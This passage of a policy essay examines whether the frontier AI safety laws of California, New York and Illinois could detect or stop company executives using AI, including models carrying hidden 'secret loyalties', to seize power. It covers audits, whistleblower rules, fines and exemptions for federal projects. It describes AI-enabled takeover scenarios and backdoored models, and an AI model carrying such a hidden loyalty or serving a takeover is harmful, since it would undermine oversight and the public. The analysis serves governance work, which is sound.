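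Of the three, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors will check whether the company follows its plan, and assess its internal controls and the senior people responsible for them. They can see whatever they reasonably need, though the company may make them read it on its premises and forbid them to take copies. Such an audit could show that nobody reviews the chief executive's use of internal models. It would probably not find a secret loyalty, because the law doesn't require auditors to look for one.

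Whistleblowers might be more useful. San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but the final amendment limited the new protections to employees responsible for addressing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who noticed strange training data might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still covers reports that a company has broken SB 53. In both California and Illinois, companies must normally share internal complaints with their officers and directors every quarter, but not with an officer or director whom the complaint accuses. That exception suits cases where an executive is plotting to seize power.

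The fines are too small to deter anyone who expects to control a country. At its mid-2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eleven minutes.

A company could make the laws more effective by writing limits on its own leaders into its published plan, since the states can fine it for breaking that plan. But it could argue that such limits have nothing to do with catastrophic risk as the laws define it. It can also change the plan and wait up to 30 days to publish the change. Legislators could fix much of this by adding illegal seizures of power to the definition of catastrophic risk and requiring auditors to examine how executives use internal models.

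Even then, the state laws might not apply to a centralised project. New York and Illinois regulate only individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups, so a federal agency that trained the AI itself would be exempt. All three laws exclude risks from lawful federal activity, and California's doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A merger could therefore remove most of the disclosure rules as well as the rivals. Congress would have to write replacement rules before it combined the companies, because afterwards the head of the project could resist new rules using AI that nobody else in the country had.
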